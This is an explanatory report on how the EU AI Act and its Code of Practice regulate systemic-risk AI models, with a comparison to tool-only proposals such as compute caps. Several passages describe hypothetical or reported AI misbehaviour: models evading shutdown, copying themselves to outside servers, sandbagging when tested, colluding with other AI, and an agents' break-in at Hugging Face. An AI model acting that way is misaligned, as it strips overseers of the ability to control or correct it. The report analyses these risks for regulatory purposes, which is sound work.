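*Article 52*, on the European Commission's site, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. This can mean notifying before training starts, because providers plan a training run before reserving thousands of chips for it. The company should therefore have estimated the computation for its larger model in advance and notified the Commission within two weeks. It should also have tracked the computation for the smaller one, in case later training took it over the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Providers send it through EU SEND, a secure file-transfer platform, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

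If a provider doesn't notify the Commission that its model meets the condition for systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider can't lawfully delay them by withholding notice.

In its notification, a provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission says that the provider must produce the evidence and that its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The natural argument is that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests. The provider should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training methods, expected tools and the length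 of text it can handle.

A company cannot escape classification by showing that its model has safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to make nerve gas, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk still exists and needs continuous management. These safeguards can help the company comply with its duties later.

A provider has to show that its model falls short of a capability level that the Act defines by reference to the most advanced models, so that level rises as those models improve. The Commission says it will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider therefore has a fairly good case for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP that does poorly on current benchmarks, and the case should improve as other developers release stronger models. The company would need better evidence for its larger model, which is at 3.6 times the threshold.

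The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it plans to reject them, it must first send a draft decision and let the provider respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

### Designation under Annex XIII

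A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may be as capable as the best models. On the wording of Article 51, it would be a systemic-risk model without any decision by the Commission. But under the guidelines, apart from a related rule for modified models, only computation triggers notification until the Commission adopts other benchmarks or thresholds. The provider of a model below the threshold therefore has little reason to notify the Commission.

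The Commission can fill this gap by designating a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must conclude, after considering seven criteria in *Annex XIII* (reproduced by Prighter), that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

The first three criteria describe how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training computation, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use. The fourth covers the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences, and refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind of model.

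The fifth criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations of what the model can do. The Commission should consider how many tasks the model performs without extra training, how well it learns new ones, "its level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. The last two criteria concern the model's reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The final criterion is the number of registered end users.

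Autonomy is therefore a reason to supervise a model. Suppose the company fine-tunes its smaller model to run an office. The model can work for a week without instructions, start extra copies of itself when there is more to do, and use a browser and the firm's bank account. Its training computation is now 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The European Commission treats autonomy and tool use as potentially decisive, and could cite these abilities when designating the model. The company would then have to manage the model's risks, but it could keep selling the model without reducing its autonomy. Under a tool-only proposal, the same abilities could be a reason to forbid the model.

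Annex XIII sets no minimum level of autonomy and doesn't weight its criteria. A model that could work unattended for a month but do only simple clerical tasks would be a weak candidate for designation, since its overall capabilities or impact must still match those of the leading models. Access to tools is also hard to assess for a model alone, because developers usually attach tools to the system built around it. If one customer connects a model to a bank account and another uses it only to summarize reports, a designation prompted by the first product would create duties that apply to the model in both.

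A designation based only on popularity would be easier to challenge, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The criteria on reach suggest that a mediocre model with 20,000 business customers could qualify, but its provider could argue that wide use alone is not enough, and no court has settled the point.

A provider's duties under an Annex XIII designation start when it learns of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. If the request is refused, it can ask again six months after the refusal.

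The European Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII. It mentioned no designation when it announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, and said the Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting. Its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes notifications by companies and technical talks with them, but no designations.

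Reports that an AI product has been "designated" need checking, because other EU laws also use that word. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That decision covered ChatGPT as an online service and did not classify any of its underlying models under the AI Act.

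### Computation as a substitute for capability

The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, similarly describes it as one relevant approximation. It describes 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

The main advantage of computation is that it can be known before release, while some abilities become clear only afterwards, according to the recital. Computation is also harder to dispute than a test score. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports computation as a practical measure for now. It notes that benchmarks lack standard methods and quickly go out of date as models reach the top scores, but it still asks for a capability-based alternative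 to the threshold.

One weakness of the threshold is that it ignores computation used when a model runs. Many models answer hard questions better if they can reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. A customer with a large budget may therefore get much more from the company's smaller model than its 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training suggests. The Act counts only computation used to improve a model before deployment, so this later computation doesn't count toward the threshold unless the provider uses the answers as training data.

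Annex XIII partly addresses this, because an evaluator can test the model with plenty of time and tools, and the Commission can designate it based on the results. That works if someone thinks to test the model and can afford to do it properly. Including computation during use in the threshold itself would be difficult, since the total would depend on how many customers the model had and what they asked it.

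Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is a more direct way to stay under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose another firm, with permission, trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including one trillion private tokens generated by the company's 400-billion-parameter model. Training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the private tokens takes another 8 × 10^23, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not count toward this total, although much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

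One argument for this exclusion is that a distilled model is usually weaker than its parent. If the parent's computation counted in full, even a tiny model for correcting spelling could inherit a frontier model's total. But the exclusion makes the threshold a poor guide to a distilled model's capability, so the Commission has to rely on evaluations to find the strong ones. A company that distils its own model may benefit less from the exclusion, because the guidelines name distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models and treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. It is unclear how far this extends to a small model with its own separate training run.

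As training gets cheaper, the 10^25 FLOP threshold can miss capable models and capture weaker ones. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation. If a new method halves the amount required, a model that once took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 7.5 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold with its abilities unchanged. Cheaper chips let more companies exceed the threshold, including some whose models are well behind the leading ones.

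Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with such changes. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve. But if a model could help someone plan a cyberattack in 2025, an equally capable model could do so in 2028, even if by then it is ordinary and a small firm can train it cheaply. A relative test would gradually stop covering such models. A fixed level of capability would keep covering them, but more companies would have to comply each year.

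Under the Act, the threshold is only a first filter. Providers can contest the classification of models that it catches wrongly, and the Commission can designate models that it misses. However, the Commission does not appear to have used its designation power. Until it does, a provider just below 10^25 FLOP can reasonably expect to avoid the systemic-risk rules, however capable its model is.

### The protein model ESM3

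Designation applies only to models that pass the first step. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the other two run on the developer's servers behind safety filters.

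This is valuable for designing vaccines and treatments, but it could also help someone design a pathogen. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release of the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgments on the model's documentation and did not test them experimentally. They also acknowledged that materials and laboratory access remain hard to obtain, and cited researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

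Under the Act's text, ESM3 could count as a general-purpose model. It can do many distinct tasks within protein biology, other software can build on its output, and the preamble treats a billion parameters and large-scale training as signs of generality. But the Commission's criterion requires a model to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, and ESM3 does neither. The guidelines also list models of weather and physical systems as examples of models that are too narrow. Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, so ESM3 is probably subject to neither the presumption nor designation. That would be odd, because Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an example of relevant inputs and outputs.

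The paper's computation figures need correction. It lists 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the Commission's figure for general-purpose models. But it also lists 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens for that version, which by the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 165 times less. The higher figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which is downloadable and worries Qureshi and colleagues most, meets neither the computation nor the language part of the criterion, and removing the language requirement would not be enough to cover it automatically.

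Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" to include broad ability within one field and then designate ESM3 under Annex XIII. It could add that interpretation to its guidelines without new legislation. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though these would not stop misuse within the EU.

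Qureshi and colleagues prefer a designation combined with new guidelines. That would be quick, but the Commission would have to show that a protein model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Annex XIII refers to thresholds for each kind of input and output, which would support comparing ESM3 with other biological models. The provider could answer that being the best at proteins does not make a model equivalent to one that can write software, practise law and plan experiments. Amending Article 51 would take years but would avoid this argument, because a dangerous model would no longer have to meet a definition based on breadth.

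### The number of models and the threshold review

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's August 2026 announcement and its FAQ on enforcement don't mention such a list. Without one, outsiders have no official count of the models above 10^25 FLOP. They have to estimate training computation from what developers disclose, which may not include the model's size or the amount of training data.

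The Commission has been preparing to reconsider the computation threshold. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), its Joint Research Centre published six studies on general-purpose models in October 2025, on subjects including computation thresholds, safety benchmarks and reach as a criterion. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Work on the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, though it was unclear whether that meant postponing it beyond 2026.

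The threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 was still 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has said that it could change the figure, add thresholds, or both, to keep the rules targeted at the most advanced models. If it raised the figure to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover the company's larger model, and the Commission would have to evaluate and designate that model to keep it in the systemic-risk class.

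## What providers must do and what the Commission can order

The provider of a systemic-risk model has four extra duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
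- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft

Under the definition given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A model that lets unskilled criminals shut down hospital computers probably poses such a risk, while one that gives a few customers bad tax advice does not.

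Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run, how much risk is too much, or how autonomous a model may be. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, along with a statement in which the chairs say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers.

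A provider can comply without signing the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows "alternative adequate means", but a provider that uses them has to persuade the Commission that they are good enough. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories mainly gain a more predictable regulator. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that the Commission has promised them "increased trust" and will concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code.

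The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. Companies that did not sign have the same four duties as signatories if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU.

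### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will assess and control systemic risks. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The company next identifies the risks its model poses. Every signatory to the Code must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, such as major accidents or a dangerous concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

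Then the company analyses each risk, using tests of the model and outside information such as records of past incidents. The testers need enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks) and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside testers must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, which can be expressed as a probability or a single word such as "moderate".

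The company itself sets the limits that determine whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Its framework describes the safeguards each tier requires and explains why a model with those safeguards would be acceptably safe. The company must leave a safety margin because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get around the safeguards.

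A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, or giving access only to vetted customers.

The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office must normally have by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The Model Report includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see what the scores are based on. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every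 six months, and sooner if something undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. New tools or more computing power at the time of use can require an update even without retraining.

### The risks every signatory must assess

For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the Code is mainly concerned with whether a model could help people do harm, either by making an attack possible for someone who lacked the skill or by making a skilled attacker more destructive. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. This can include political persuasion that Article 5 doesn't cover because no individual suffers significant harm, but the Code applies only if a systemic-risk model is involved.

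Loss of control is different because the model itself may be the source of the danger. The Code defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model obeys shutdown commands on most days but works around them when a task is nearly finished, its operators have already lost some control because they can't reliably shut it down, even if it never escapes to another server.

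The Code distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Relevant capabilities include evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, automating AI research and recognizing when someone is testing it. Relevant tendencies include acting against human intentions, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI models. A model might be able to copy itself but never try, or it might keep trying and fail. A provider needs evidence about both capabilities and tendencies, since later training could give a model that tries and fails the ability to succeed.

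Such evidence is hard to collect because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods to minimize this problem, but it can't guarantee that they work. If the model produces a chain of thought, which is written reasoning before its answer, outside evaluators also get access to it. Providers must tell the AI Office about developments that affect how well safeguards work, and the Code gives the example of a model's reasoning becoming harder to read.

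The Code's security rules also count AI models as possible insider threats, along with disgruntled employees and spies. Providers must therefore run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to make it harder for the models to copy their own parameters out. They must also guard against sabotage of training. At a minimum, providers must protect against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access.

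These security rules exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, and they stop applying once a provider releases its own model's parameters. The exemptions make sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but they leave a gap for loss of control, because a less capable model could still seriously damage a company by sabotaging its systems. The other duties to assess and mitigate loss of control continue to apply.

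Take the company whose 70-billion-parameter model can run an office for a week without instructions, and suppose the Commission has designated it as a systemic-risk model. The company might define three tiers for loss of control:

1. The model can finish long office tasks but fails at every step of copying itself to an outside server.
2. It can complete some of the steps, such as renting the server, but not all of them.
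3. It can complete every step and keep running after its operator tries to shut it down.

If tests put the model in the second tier, the framework might require the company to block purchases of computing power and have a second program watch the model's actions. In the third tier, it might forbid release until the company had much stronger controls. These tiers would fit the Code's format, but another company could draw the lines elsewhere, or release a third-tier model with safeguards if it could justify that choice.

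### How autonomy enters the assessment

The European Commission's FAQ on AI agents lists the parts of the safety chapter that deal with a model's autonomy and use in agents. The table shows how they apply to the office model.

| Provision | What the provider must or may consider | In the office model |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | The ability to operate autonomously | How long it can work without instructions |
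| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Long-term planning, forecasting and strategy | Whether it can pursue a goal over several months |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | The browser and the bank account |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | The level of human oversight | Whether a person approves payments |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interactions with other AI models and systems | Haggling with a supplier's AI agent |
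| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Testing under conditions that match likely misuse and expected use | Tests with payment tools attached |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques that make groups of AI agents safer | An identifier that shows other agents which model they are dealing with |

A model is hard to judge without the tools that customers attach to it. The office model may look harmless in a chat window but behave very differently with a browser, a budget and a week to work unsupervised. The testing rule in Appendix 3.2 therefore requires the provider to test it with tools like those its customers are expected to use, and with at least as much skill as a relevant attacker would have.

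None of these provisions sets a maximum level of autonomy. The appendices list autonomy as a possible source of risk that the company must take into account, and Measure 5.1 mentions agent safety techniques only as examples of safeguards. If an upgrade let the office model work alone for a month instead of a week, the company would have to reconsider its risk assessment and perhaps add safeguards. The company would have to stop only if it could not make the resulting risk acceptable.

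A provider could reduce a model's autonomy as a safeguard, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment over €500, or it could keep the model fully autonomous and monitor it more closely. The Code allows either approach if it works. Supporters of tool-only rules would object that monitoring may fail once a model can outwit the people and programs watching it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring providers to test whether their safeguards hold under attack, but it lets them judge whether the results are good enough.

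### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must report an incident if their model's involvement led to it directly or indirectly, or if they have reasonable grounds to suspect this. The deadline runs from the day they learn of the model's involvement.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own parameters | 5 days |
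| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

After that, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The cybersecurity category has a weaker legal basis than the others. The Institute for Law & AI explains that lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules for models. The definition covers harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so an attack that only steals data or takes over accounts may fall outside it. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. OpenAI reported its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing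 AI models, but did not report at least one other incident.

It is also unclear how far the duty covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, but a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that an incident involving both a marketed model and an internal one should be reportable in full, and that the EU should find a way to cover internal models whose actions have substantial effects in Europe. For now, a provider that reads the duty narrowly could choose not to report an accident involving only an unreleased model.

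### The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from any provider of a general-purpose model. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), so a company may get a chance to clear up a problem informally.

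If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that would let the Commission inspect source code, model parameters and hosting infrastructure. This access could matter a great deal for loss-of-control risks, because testers who see only a model's answers may not notice that it is hiding an ability.

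Article 93 covers the measures that the Commission can request. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

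The first point leaves out Article 55, so the Commission can't use that point to make a provider improve a poor risk assessment. The Commission can instead test the model and request mitigation, restrict the model, or fine the provider for breaking Article 55.

These measures are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information, even if its model turns out to be safe.

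### Whether a recall could act as a capability restriction

Suppose the AI Office tests the office model and finds that it can rent servers, copy itself onto them and keep working after a customer cancels the subscription. The company offers to block the model from buying computing power. The Commission could accept this offer and make it binding under Article 93(3), part of which ai-act-law.eu reproduces. But if testers get around the block in an afternoon and the company has no better safeguard to offer, the Commission could ask the company to recall the model.

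Every EU customer, including a dentist who used the model only to send invoices, would then lose access to it because of what it can do. The result would be much like a capability restriction on that model.

Article 93 is unclear about what the Commission must prove before requesting a recall. A recall must be "necessary and appropriate", but only the point on mitigation requires an evaluation to have raised serious and substantiated concern. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a recall without first evaluating the model. That would be odd, because the Commission would need stronger evidence to request a content filter than to take the whole product off the market. A court would probably expect good evidence for a recall anyway, because EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. Under the recital in Springlex (2024), providers also have the procedural rights found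 in the EU's general law on product enforcement, including the right to respond and to receive reasons.

In practice, the Commission would probably need to show that the office model can copy itself under realistic conditions, that the possible harm is large enough to count as systemic, that the company's safeguards do not contain the model, and that nothing milder, such as limiting it to vetted customers, would be enough. Systemic harm might be the hardest to prove if nobody had yet been harmed, because the Commission would have to explain how one company's runaway office assistant could endanger the EU as a whole.

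Even a successful recall would be narrower than the limits in a tool-only proposal. It would apply only to the office model, so a rival could keep selling an equally capable one until the Commission built a case against that one too. The company could also bring its model back with the same abilities if it found better ways to control them. The recall would remove the model from the EU market without deleting it or preventing its use elsewhere. If the company had let people download the parameters, taking down the link would not retrieve the copies they already had.

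### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended largely on companies' cooperation to examine their models. OpenAI voluntarily offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its own powers took effect.

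The Commission's first formal step was to send information requests on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026). Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

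Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the most detailed account of the Commission's questions. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure to stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Other questions were about copyright, and some of these went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

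These were "simple" requests, the first stage of a longer process. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission appears not to have announced a fine, a recall or a formal evaluation of a model by early December 2026. Mätzler's analysis of enforcement, published on 2 December, was still about the August requests.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety staff across the office. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring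 because the office competes with AI companies for staff.

The Digital Omnibus on AI has given this small office more to do. If the company sells its office model as a finished assistant, the AI Office now supervises the assistant as well as the model, so it can investigate the model's systemic risks and whether the assistant breaks the bans in Article 5. With one regulator responsible for both, problems should be less likely to be missed, and officials can use what they learn about the model when they examine the assistant. But the same staff may have to deal with a manipulative companion app and a model that can copy itself at the same time.

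The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser to the AI Office. It has also opened separate channels for whistleblowers, public complaints about AI systems, and companies that build on other providers' models. These channels may be especially useful for finding problems with internal tests, which outsiders rarely see.

### Whether providers set their own limits

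Critics of the Code can argue that it lets companies assess themselves. A provider defines its risk tiers, chooses many of the tests, estimates the danger and decides whether the result is acceptable, and it has a financial incentive to decide that it is. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite decisions while both following the Code, and the more cautious one might lose customers to the other.

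Defenders can reply that these decisions are not final. The AI Office sees the unredacted framework and the reasons for each release, and the Code requires companies to justify their limits as well as apply them. If a provider set a limit far too high, the Commission could test the model, demand better safeguards or fine the provider under Article 55, whether or not it had signed the Code. It also makes sense to let companies set the first limits, because researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, and a limit written into law in 2025 might already be based on the wrong test.

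This reply works best against obvious abuses. The AI Office could fairly easily reject a company's claim that a self-copying model with no safeguards was acceptable. A company that rates the risk "moderate" and supports this with 200 pages of tests is much harder to challenge, because neither the Act nor the Code defines how much risk is too much. The Commission would have to defend its own judgment in court, with perhaps 40 safety staff, against a company that knows the model far better.

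Common standards could narrow the differences between companies. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have called for industry-led safety standards, developed alongside government oversight, partly to avoid a "race to the bottom". Such standards would help a cautious company that fears losing business to a reckless one. They would not fully answer the critics, because the industry would still have a large say in how much risk everyone else must accept. The Commission could answer the critics better by publishing a decision that rejects a provider's limit and explains what a safer one would look like.

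## How tool-only proposals draw the line

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model decides how autonomous the model may be, and the Commission can challenge that decision. Tool-only proposals would set that limit in law instead. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes such a law in some detail, with numerical caps and a table of risk tiers.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

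AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions. Aguirre uses the letters for autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and reserves the term for systems that are high in all three. An appendix to the essay explains when a system is high in each.

| Property | A system is strong if it can | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
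| Autonomy | Do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Match human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general model, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

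AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero learns to play games, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model that was new when Aguirre wrote. GPT-4 represents an older generation of chatbots that could do little on their own.

Developers train AI systems to reach goals without telling them how, so they can't reliably predict what methods a system will use. Aguirre thinks this unpredictability is most dangerous when a system has all three properties, because a system that lacks one is easier to control. A trading bot acts alone and may beat human traders, but it can only trade. A brilliant chatbot that only answers questions needs a person to carry out its plans, and that person can refuse. An assistant that runs errands all day but is worse than its owner at most things will make mistakes that the owner can notice and undo. A system strong in all three could make a plan in almost any field,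 carry it out unsupervised and outperform the people trying to stop it.

Many of the dangers Aguirre describes would remain even if such a system obeyed its owner perfectly. A few companies could use obedient AGI to take over most of the economy's work, for example, and a country might go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. The program therefore restricts these systems whatever their purpose.

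In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts systems with only one or two of the properties as tools. Tools can still be dangerous, and he compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He writes that systems with two of the properties would take major effort to manage, and that an expert virology model should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. That exception would suit the protein model ESM3, which the Act's systemic-risk rules probably don't cover.

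### The four measures

The first measure, compute accounting, would have developers report the total computation used to train and run any model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. They would start with documented quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output.

Both Aguirre and the Act leave out failed experiments when counting training compute, but only Aguirre includes the training of any larger model from which a smaller one learned. Under the Act, the distilled 30-billion-parameter model described earlier counts as 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre would add the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train its 400-billion-parameter parent, for a total of about 3.9 × 10^25, so distillation would not help a developer stay under a limit.

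The second measure sets hard caps, starting at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. By the usual estimate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the training cap at about 11 trillion parameters. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that no developer had trained a system that large.

The cap on running speed would prevent a system from thinking much faster than people do. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed roughly 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to keep up with human text processing. The later o3, which reasoned at much greater length, would probably have needed about 10^20 to solve a set of hard puzzles as quickly as a competent person. The cap may be awkward to apply to popular services because the appendix approximates a model's running speed by the speed of the whole computer cluster behind it, which could make a chatbot serving millions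 of separate customers look like one enormous system.

*How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Keep the Future Human, proposes enforcing the caps partly through chips. Only a few companies can design and manufacture the most advanced ones. Each chip could contain a secret cryptographic key, and a "governor", such as the manufacturer, could license a limited amount of computation at a time. The model would stop if the governor withheld the next license. The governor could also check where a chip was by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light.

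The United States would act first by asking companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the caps. It could lower them as algorithms improved or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

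The third measure is strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. A victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless, and everyone responsible for creating or hosting the system, but not its users, could be liable for the harm. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a developer to stop work that endangered the public.

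A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system meets at least one of these conditions:

- It was trained and runs on little computation, at most a tenth of the caps.
- It is weak, meaning roughly below human experts at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, so that even modest changes would not let it do complex tasks without direct human involvement.
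- It is provably safe and controllable, or a risk analysis finds that the expected harm is negligible.

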